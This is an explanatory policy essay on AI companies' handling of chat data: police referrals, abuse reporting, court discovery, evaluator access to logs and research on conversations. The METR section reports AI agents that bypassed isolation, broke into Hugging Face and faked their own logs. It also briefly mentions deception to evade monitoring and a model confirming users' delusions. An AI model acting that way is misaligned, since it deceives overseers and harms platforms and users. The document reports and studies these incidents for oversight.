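A therapist also knows much more about a patient than a reviewer at an AI company knows about a user, and has more ways to respond. She has met the patient, can ask what he meant, and can see him again. She can change his treatment or try to have him admitted to hospital. The reviewer reads text from a stranger who may be drunk, joking or writing a screenplay, and can do little except dismiss the flag, close the account or call the police. These differences are the main reason to set a company's threshold for disclosure higher than a therapist's.

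Companies also make this decision at a much larger scale than therapists do. A therapist may face it a few times in a career, so a cautious one makes a few unnecessary calls. A company that is equally cautious with hundreds of millions of users could send the police to thousands of people who would never have hurt anyone. Some of those visits will go badly, particularly when the person is armed, frightened or in a mental health crisis. That risk is also a sound reason for OpenAI not to refer most self-harm cases to the police.

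The strongest evidence for caution comes from therapy. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted duties to warn, and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. He attributes the increase to patients who stop confiding and therapists who avoid dangerous patients. A comparison between states can't rule out every other cause, and a chatbot user who stops confiding may lose less than a patient who does. But the study is evidence against assuming that more warnings always mean fewer deaths.

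The case for a lower threshold begins with the fact that the police can find out more than the company can. They can check whether someone owns guns, has a criminal record or has already frightened the neighbours, while the company has only the chat. On this view, a reviewer should pass on anything troubling and let people with better information decide, rather than try to predict violence herself. The potential victims have a great deal at stake, and a chatbot company may be the only party that has seen the warning. In August 2026, OpenAI's report to the FBI led to the arrest of a Florida man who had described detailed plans to kill his former girlfriend, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents.

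This argument is persuasive when the police respond with a quiet check, but much less so when they make an arrest, as with the Brazilian farmer who spent 54 days in custody. A company can't control what the police do after it contacts them, so it should consider their likely response when setting its threshold for reporting, including in countries where police treat suspects badly.

How low the threshold for police referrals should be depends on numbers that nobody has published. Suppose a company makes 200 referrals in a quarter, and 40 concern people who would otherwise have attacked someone. It then lowers its threshold, makes 2,000 referrals and reaches 60 such people. The lower threshold prevents 20 more attacks but also sends the police to 1,780 more people who posed no danger. People would disagree about whether that tradeoff is acceptable, but OpenAI's actual figures would at least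 let them debate the real one.

False alarms are also hard to count, because someone the police stop in time looks much the same afterwards as someone who never meant to act. But OpenAI could ask the police what they found and publish how often they closed a case without action, discovered a weapon or brought charges. It could also follow up a sample of cases just below its threshold for reporting. Without such figures, pressure will probably lead companies to report more, because a missed killer makes headlines around the world, while a needless visit by armed police to a family's home rarely makes the news.

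### Reports of child abuse material

Companies have no such discretion over child sexual abuse material. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, requires an online provider that gains actual knowledge of apparent abuse material to report it as soon as reasonably possible. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. Reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse. A report can include the material and details of the user and the child, according to OpenAI, and NCMEC reviews it and sends it to the police. The provider must preserve the contents of the report for a year after submitting it. The largest companies face fines of up to $1 million for repeated, wilful failures to report.

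The statute does not require anyone to look for the material. This is partly for constitutional reasons, because a company that searched on the government's orders could count as the government's agent, and its searches would then generally need warrants. A company that searches voluntarily avoids this problem, but its search method can still affect whether the police need a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a man's email attachments to known abuse images. A federal appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to open the attachments because no Google employee had opened them first. Other appeals courts have disagreed.

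A zero-data-retention agreement does not remove the duty to report, because that duty depends on what a provider knows, not on how long it meant to keep the data. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company scans images as customers submit them and keeps any that look like abuse material for human review, even when the customer has such an agreement.

OpenAI filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, up from about 75,000 a year earlier. The increase of about two-thirds doesn't measure growth in abuse, because a company files more reports when it gains users, accepts more uploads or searches harder, and OpenAI sometimes files several for one user or image. Investigators have to sort through them all. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes common standards to make reports more useful and reduce that burden. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against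 online child sexual abuse* announced support for investigators and the release of a new tool for detecting abuse material.

A mandatory duty to report works better for child sexual abuse images than it would for threats, because the images are themselves illegal. Reviewers have to recognise an image but don't have to predict what its owner will do, though they still make mistakes. In 2021 Google reported a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, the New York Times reported in 2022.

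Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear how far this requirement applies to private conversations with a chatbot.

### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

The largest court-ordered disclosure of chats so far arose from a copyright lawsuit, not from concern about danger. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had infringed its copyright by training on its articles and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. The newspaper wanted to see how often ChatGPT had reproduced the articles in its responses to users.

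On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The plaintiffs had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to erase the evidence. OpenAI normally removed deleted and temporary chats within 30 days, and it objected that having to store them indefinitely broke its promises to users. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

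One user tried to intervene, arguing that the order amounted to a nationwide surveillance programme. Wang rejected the comparison because a private company was only keeping data it already held, for the limited purposes of a lawsuit. That description was accurate, but it did little to reassure users who had deleted conversations and believed they were gone. The order affected millions of people who were not parties to the case.

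OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. The chats OpenAI had already set aside remained available to the plaintiffs, and it had to keep preserving data from certain accounts the plaintiffs had identified.

By then the newspaper had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and OpenAI had offered 20 million, drawn from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that matched the plaintiffs' terms, saying that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. She reasoned that even chats containing no copied articles could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence, because they showed what people use ChatGPT for. She considered users' privacy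 adequately protected by the small size of the sample relative to the tens of billions of stored chats, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting who could see the data.

Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had cited an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls, but he found that case different because ChatGPT's users had submitted their messages voluntarily. He also held that a court need not choose the least intrusive way to obtain relevant evidence.

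In a US civil case, a court does not consider why a company kept a record. A party can generally obtain it if it is relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged. If a company stores chats for two years to catch repeat offenders, a copyright owner, business rival or divorcing spouse can also obtain them by persuading a judge that they matter to the case. Even a company that deletes chats quickly can be ordered to stop deleting them, as OpenAI was. The customers exempt from that order included those whose chats OpenAI never stored, which is one reason some businesses want to hold the records themselves.

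Safety records can also become evidence against the company that made them. The parents of the 16-year-old Californian allege in their complaint that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. A jury may judge a company more harshly for not acting on a flag than for never flagging the messages. This could lead companies to act on more flags, or to make and keep fewer.

### Search warrants and privilege

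Governments are demanding this data more often. OpenAI received 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62. In the next six months, it received 146 such requests.

In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. An undercover agent was chatting with the suspected administrator of child abuse sites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts. The prompts were harmless, and one was a request about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The agents didn't know the man's name, so they asked OpenAI to find the account behind the prompts and hand over its details and other conversations. No safety classifier would have flagged the Holmes request, and it became evidence only because OpenAI still had it.

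Courts exclude some relevant records because a privilege protects them. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for conversations between patients and licensed psychotherapists. If Ruth had told her therapist about Peter, a federal court would normally keep the notes out of a lawsuit. No comparable privilege covers what she told a chatbot. Altman called for such a privilege in July 2025, saying that people tell ChatGPT the most personal things in their lives.

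The first rulings on privilege concern legal advice, and they reach different conclusions. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February 2026, a defendant in a fraud case had used Claude to work out his defence and then shared the results with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that no privilege applied, because Claude is not a lawyer and the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use it. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy lets it collect users' messages, train on them and disclose them to the authorities. He left open whether a chat could be privileged if a lawyer had directed it.

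In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided the same month, a company demanded records of how a former employee, who was suing it without a lawyer, had used ChatGPT. A magistrate judge in Michigan refused the demand under the work-product rule, which protects material people prepare for a lawsuit. People lose that protection mainly by revealing the material to an opponent. The woman had revealed nothing to her former employer by typing into ChatGPT, and the judge regarded such programs as tools rather than persons. The two judges disagree less than the results suggest, because attorney-client privilege depends more on confidentiality than work-product protection does. But if other courts follow Rakoff, every clause that lets an AI company read or report chats will make it harder for users to claim that those chats were confidential.

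A new privilege for conversations with AI could keep Ruth's transcript out of a lawsuit between Peter and their employer. Altman's proposal would probably not stop the AI company's own reviewers from reading it, and any workable version would need an exception for emergencies. The privilege also might not cover the flag or the reviewer's note, since the company wrote those about her and they don't record anything she said.

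## Sharing monitoring data with outside evaluators and other companies

An outside evaluator mostly wants to know what the AI system did and whether the company's monitoring would have caught it, whereas police and plaintiffs usually ask about a user. The evaluator may need the same transcripts and flags, but in this case a company can also do harm by sharing too little. If only the company can read the logs of its own system's misbehaviour, nobody else can tell whether it has understood the problem or is playing it down.

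### The transcripts OpenAI showed METR

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Hundreds of them then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On July 29, OpenAI announced that the two organisations would publish the terms of their work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes those terms.

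The evaluators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR noticed no sign that it had. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack.

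OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and it agreed on seven questions with the evaluators. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it fitted a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The evaluators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers.

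METR could describe the scope and terms in outline, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. In its account of the terms, METR mentions no right for OpenAI to veto the report. OpenAI withheld some figures, such as the agents' budgets, and details of how it had trained the main model. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR judged that, apart from the cuts it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

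On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts that it had selected, and then some 200 more. METR worked out that this set covered only a minority of the attack, and OpenAI later put the share at roughly 30%. METR didn't get a nearly complete set until the third visit, when OpenAI selected the transcripts with a simple search that METR could check. METR learned only then that some agents had faked entries in their own logs. Without the third invitation, METR would probably have published an honest report that missed this.

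### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR staff also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the company's internal report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

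The reviewers still thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. A reader of the public version could easily have reached the same conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much, a mistake that would matter more as models became more capable.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, and did neither. But the reviewers worked only from a report that Anthropic wrote, so they saw the examples Anthropic chose to include. Readers of the review have even less information, because they know which conclusion the examples supported but can't judge how serious the examples were.

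Anthropic has since changed its terms. On October 15 it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

The public did not see more evidence when evaluators got more access, since evaluators who see more of a company's secrets will have more to leave out of their reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI speeds up the company's own research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers move faster.

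METR could still publish conclusions that the company might not welcome. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said it was plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

| METR's subject | What METR saw | What the company could cut | What it cut |
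|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face (August 2026) | About 1,300 transcripts, on OpenAI's premises | Any non-public information except outline terms | All but thirty quotations of raw reasoning, some figures, training details |
| Misalignment risk at Anthropic (October 2026) | Internal risk report | Any part, or the whole review | Nothing |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's research (November 2026) | Private risk report and extensive other data | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

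### How much access evaluators should have

The Decoder reported in the summer of 2026 that METR wants companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation. So far, outside researchers get such access only by invitation. METR admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right to the logs would have much less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations.

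In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges points out that a bank can't send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A right of access would solve that problem, but it would not weaken the social ties that METR acknowledges between some of its staff and employees of AI companies.

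Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends confidentiality on the grounds that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The first reason is particularly strong for cyberattack logs, which can contain working passwords and instructions for repeating the attack. As with lawsuits, a company obliged to hand over its records might also keep fewer of them.

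The risk of helping competitors or criminals is a better reason to limit what evaluators publish than what they read. An evaluator working under contract in OpenAI's office is neither, and the company can still cut dangerous details from the published text. Privacy is a reason to limit what evaluators read, because users lose some privacy when a stranger reads their conversations, even if nothing is published. Evaluators therefore have a strong claim to complete records of a company's own tests and a weaker one to customers' chats.

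Confidentiality also does more harm here than in accounting. An investor can rely on an auditor's private checks partly because accountants largely agree on how to do them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. If experts disagree about what the evidence means, other experts need to see it, and an evaluator's verdict can't fully replace it.

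Companies and evaluators have settled on several compromises. The most useful is a confidentiality agreement with an exception that lets METR disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Reading the data on company premises helps keep copies from spreading, but it leaves evaluators short of time. METR ran several automated searches of OpenAI's transcripts and did not have time to read much of the resulting analysis.

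Evaluators can also pool what they learn from several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's summary, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved the non-public evidence METR could use.

Evaluators can also reuse the data they receive. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concerns the February 2026 report, drew on some non-public information that Anthropic had shared for an earlier review. That seems harmless, since both reviews concerned the same company's risks. But an access agreement should state whether evaluators may reuse information this way and how long they may keep it.

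### Whose data the logs contain

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to write software. One transcript might contain the bank's code, an engineer's complaint about her manager and a customer's account number. The bank can agree to let an evaluator read its code. It can also agree on behalf of the engineer and the customer, but neither of them has consented in any ordinary sense. OpenAI's consumer privacy policy doesn't cover content that the company handles for business customers. Each business's contract with OpenAI governs that content, and an engineer has probably never seen her employer's contract.

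OpenAI may have given METR data belonging to people who had never dealt with OpenAI. Its test transcripts seem easier to share because the agents were working on OpenAI's own tasks and not for a customer. But the agents took private database records and private code from Hugging Face and shared them on their message board, and OpenAI gave METR the contents of that board.

Evaluators would find it hard to investigate a theft without seeing the stolen data, and asking every owner for consent first could take months. They can reasonably go ahead without consent if they use the data only for the investigation, keep no copies and publish none of it. METR left out the names of some outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident.

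### Signals between companies

Companies also warn each other about users. The best-known scheme is Lantern, which the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, launched in November 2023. A participating company uploads a "signal", such as the email address or username of an account that broke its rules on child sexual exploitation, the digital fingerprint of an abuse image, or a keyword that abusers use. Another participant can check the signal against its own platform and review what it finds under its own rules, and may then remove an account or report it to the authorities. The Tech Coalition describes a signal as a clue for further investigation, not proof.

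During the pilot, the file-storage company Mega shared links it had removed for containing abuse material. Meta followed up on them and removed more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts. In its transparency report for 2024, the Tech Coalition counted 296,336 new signals that year, bringing the total to 1,064,380. It also counted enforcement against 102,082 accounts, but these figures don't show what share of the signals were wrong.

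Participants must train their staff and follow rules on what they share, and the Tech Coalition commissioned a human rights assessment of the programme. Lantern's narrow purpose may protect people as much as these safeguards do. Ruth's despair and her anger at Peter have nothing to do with child abuse, so a company would have no grounds for uploading her details.

OpenAI's policy is much broader. OpenAI tells European users that it receives information about them from unnamed "trusted security and safety partners". It may also pass their data to "industry peers" to protect the public's safety, or if it decides in its sole discretion that someone has broken its terms. This wording could cover a warning about Ruth, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has ever sent such a warning.

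US law makes it easier to share such a warning than the conversation behind it. The Stored Communications Act bans providers from revealing the contents of communications, even to other companies, but lets them give other records about a customer to anyone except a government body. If the Act covers chatbots, a company could share Ruth's email address and account history more freely than the conversation itself, which the recipient would need to check the warning.

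One company's mistake could spread to others. In 2021, Google reported a father in San Francisco over a medical photo of his son. Lantern did not exist then, but suppose Google could have uploaded the photo's fingerprint and the father's email address to it. A second company that found the same photo in his backups would see a match and might take it as confirmation, although the match would only repeat Google's mistake. If that company then closed his account and uploaded its own signal, a third company would see two warnings.

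The police cleared him, but a correction would have to reach every company that had received the signal, and he couldn't ask for one without knowing which companies those were. He would more likely lose his accounts one after another and appeal each decision separately, without learning that they had a common source. A European user could ask OpenAI for the personal data it holds about them, which might reveal such a signal.

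American credit law offers a partial model. A lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them which agency supplied it, and they can dispute errors in the report. An AI company that acts against a user because of another company's signal could likewise tell the user who sent it and let them dispute errors. It could delay the notice during an investigation, since immediate notice might help a real abuser destroy evidence, but it should eventually tell the user. A company that withdraws a signal should also have to tell everyone it sent the signal to.

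### Reuse of official incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Most categories of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. An incident that hurts nobody can still count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face qualifies.

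A company can comply without sharing any transcripts, because a report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, and a short, plain description.

SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. The office may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 it must also publish an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information. The law has no general rule that limits the agencies receiving a report to the purpose for which the company filed it, and it doesn't govern what evaluators or other companies do with the underlying logs.

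American pilots can report safety problems to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration may not use those reports to punish them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The rule exists because people report more when a report won't be used against them. Lawmakers could protect AI incident reports in the same way and still let courts and regulators obtain the original logs, so that a company couldn't hide evidence by reporting it.

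## Company research on users' conversations

AI companies study what their users do by running software over millions of ordinary conversations and publishing the totals. Much of what the public knows about how often people talk to chatbots about suicide, delusions or loneliness comes from this research. Ruth's conversation could be part of such a study, and she would probably never find out.

### How Clio turns chats into statistics

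The best-documented tool for this work is Anthropic's Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. It shows staff what people use Claude for without requiring anyone to read the chats (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

A researcher starts with a question, such as what the user is asking for. A Claude model reads each sampled chat and answers in at most two sentences, under instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details. For Ruth's chat, the answer might be that the user expressed suicidal thoughts and anger at a colleague. Tamkin and colleagues call each attribute of a chat a facet. Some facets, like the number of messages, need only a count.

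Other software then converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar summaries get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, uses these numbers to sort the summaries into clusters. Ruth's would probably be grouped with summaries of other chats about despair and trouble at work. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. It counts accounts as well as conversations because one person could write a hundred similar chats.

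For each remaining cluster, a Claude model reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information. Analysts see only the clusters that pass this check. The whole process costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations, so a company can repeat it often.

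Tamkin and colleagues tested these protections on 5,000 conversations. They counted information as private if it could identify a person or a small group, such as a 15-person business. An automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor had correctly judged 98% of 1,237 test examples, but it is also an AI model, so it could overlook the same details as the model that wrote the summaries. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways to extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

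People still had to read some chats to check that Clio was accurate. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries correct. Half of these conversations were a random sample, and half came from those that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged as potentially harmful, so here too a flag made a person more likely to read a chat.

### One tool for research and enforcement

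Anthropic also uses Clio to detect abuse, with some of the privacy protections switched off. These safety runs keep small clusters and skip the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Hiding small clusters would protect a user whose conversations are unusual, but it would also hide a group of ten scammers.

In one case, Clio grouped chats from many accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single chat broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and Anthropic removed them. The company does not ban anyone based on a Clio cluster alone.

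Anthropic has also used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers. A model rated 500,000 chats from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and Tamkin and colleagues compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags. The classifiers had wrongly flagged many requests for help with job applications, as well as combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. The scale lists potential self-harm as an example of a 4 ("very concerning"), so Ruth's chat would probably have scored at least 4.

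Research can also aid enforcement. When a research run reveals violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The results don't name anyone, but the team could use them to decide what to look for in a safety run.

The US National Institutes of Health automatically issues a Certificate of Confidentiality to the human studies it funds if they collect identifiable, sensitive information. The certificate generally bars researchers from giving that information to police or courts without the person's consent. Company research on chats normally has no such protection, and even if a study is perfectly anonymous, the company still has the original transcripts.

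### What the studies have found

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of suicidal planning and two other kinds of distress among ChatGPT users. The last column below is based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
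| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, and the figure for suicidal messages also includes implicit signs. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change such low figures significantly. False alarms can also inflate them. If 0.02% of users showed signs of psychosis, a classifier that caught them all but wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else would put the figure at 0.07%. The estimates are good evidence that a large service has many users in distress, but weak evidence of the exact number.

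*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reports two studies. In the first, OpenAI ran 25 classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, dependence or the chatbot's use of pet names. No person read the chats. OpenAI also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on a given day was added to this group until the study ended. OpenAI linked the classifiers' results to each user's internal identifier and to any answers they gave in a pop-up survey.

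The second study was a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days on accounts created for the trial. In both studies, very heavy use was associated with signs of emotional dependence, and a small number of users had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The association doesn't show whether heavy use causes dependence or the reverse.

An independent ethics board approved the trial, whose participants had signed up for research. Phang and colleagues cite only OpenAI's own data policy for the analysis of conversations from users who had not signed up, so those users relied on the company to protect their interests.

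Anthropic has used Clio for several studies of personal conversations. In 2025, it found that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling chats, usually for safety reasons, such as when users asked for dangerous weight-loss advice. Users also tended to sound more positive as these chats went on, though this doesn't show that they still felt better the next day. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimated that in about 6% of a million chats, people sought advice on what to do next in their own lives.

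In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied whether Claude might be distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. A small model screened 1.5 million chats from one week in December 2025, and a larger one rated the relevant chats on a scale from "none" to "severe". About 0.076% of chats had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one chat in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In a service with 100 million chats a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 and 300,000 chats a day.

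When Sharma and colleagues checked the model's ratings against human judgements, more than 95% were within one level. That is a loose test for a four-level scale, because a model that rated every moderate case as severe would still pass. The study's comparisons are more reliable than its totals. About 8% of chats about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of chats about software development.

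Claude most often risked distorting the user's picture of what somebody else was thinking or feeling. In some chats, it called someone a narcissist based only on the user's account. If Ruth's chatbot had said that about Peter, the study would have counted it as a risk to Ruth but would not have recorded any harm to Peter, because its definitions concern the user.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of the conversations it studied. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people break its rules, but could not block unwelcome findings.

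To protect users' privacy, Anthropic showed the outside researchers only categories and percentages, so they could not check whether Claude had classified a chat correctly. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if a question requires one, and that its descriptions sometimes exaggerate harm. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading.

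### The rules for research on people

American research ethics rests largely on the Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote in the 1970s after the public learned that government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The report sets out three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to let people decide whether to take part, and to protect those who are less able to decide. Beneficence requires them to limit harm and increase benefit. Justice requires them to distribute the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

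The Common Rule turns these principles into regulation for research that about 20 federal departments and agencies conduct or fund. It defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through contact, or whose identifiable private information a researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates. Information is private if, for instance, the person gave it for a specific purpose and reasonably expects it won't become public. It is identifiable if the researcher knows, or could readily work out, who the person is.

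This definition leaves out a lot of secondary research. If a researcher receives only de-identified records, there is no human subject, and the rule does not require consent or review. Pisani, Gallo and colleagues, in *Authors' Reply*, note that ethics boards often take this view of secondary analyses. A researcher who sees identifiable records can still qualify for an exemption by recording nothing that identifies anyone and agreeing not to contact or re-identify the people in them.

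Researchers who need to keep identifiable records can ask people for broad consent, which covers studies that nobody has planned yet. They must describe the types of research, the information they will use, whether they might share it and how long they will keep it. They must also tell people that refusing carries no penalty.

An ethics board can instead waive consent, but only if the research poses no more than minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver. If the research uses identifiable records, it must also be impracticable without them. The waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare, and researchers should inform people afterwards where appropriate. A board cannot waive consent for someone who was asked for broad consent and refused.

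An AI company that pays for its own research usually doesn't have to follow the Common Rule, which applies to federally funded research. Some private research falls under other rules, such as those for testing drugs and medical devices, and Maryland applies the federal standards to all research on people in the state. Eysenbach (2025) points out in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* that many companies have no ethics board.

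Working with a university doesn't necessarily close this gap. In 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to test whether other people's emotional posts affected their own. Cornell University's ethics board decided that the study fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had access only to the results. Anthropic's pilot divided the work similarly. The company held the identifiable records but was outside the rule, and an American university that receives only totals probably has no human subjects under the rule's definition.

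### What an ethics board would ask about Ruth

If Ruth's chatbot company did have to follow the Common Rule, she would be a human subject if its researchers could readily connect her transcript to her account. Peter could be one too, since the transcript names him and describes his behaviour. US officials faced this question around 2000, when the father of a woman in a twin study at Virginia Commonwealth University objected to a questionnaire that asked her about his health. They criticised the university's board for not considering whether relatives were also subjects.

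The board's decision would depend on the study. It could reasonably waive consent if software only counted suicidal conversations. The added risk to Ruth would be small, and asking everyone for permission would distort the count, because people in crisis might be less likely to reply.

A study that followed Ruth for three months and linked her chats to a survey would be harder to approve, because it would create a new record of her mental health. The board might ask the researchers to store the key to participants' identities separately, destroy it by a set date and include a notice in the survey. If the researchers wanted to publish long quotations from her chat, the board should require her consent, since her colleagues could recognise the quarrel.

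A researcher who samples only flagged chats, such as Ruth's, is studying people whom a company already suspects of being dangerous or in danger, so a leak would do more harm than a leak from a random sample. *Research Using Secondary Data*, by PRIMR, an association for people who work in research ethics, advises ethics boards to develop the skills to recognize when secondary data could be used to re-identify people. A board would need those skills here, because a flag, a time and a job title might together be enough to identify Ruth.

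Ruth's opt-out from training might not keep her conversations out of research. For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic took coding conversations only from consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. It reports no such filter for ordinary Claude chats, which are much more likely to include a conversation like Ruth's.

### Whether de-identification is enough

Herington, Li and Pisani (2024), in *Expanding the Role of Justice in Secondary Research Using Digital Psychological Data*, argue that de-identification does not address a range of ethical risks and that research ethics should pay more attention to justice. Pisani had earlier helped design a crisis line's programme for sharing conversations with researchers. In Eysenbach's summary of their position, researchers who use de-identified data without explicit permission should also produce socially valuable knowledge, share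 the benefits and burdens fairly, be open about how they use data, let people withdraw, give those affected a say in the research and report the results responsibly.

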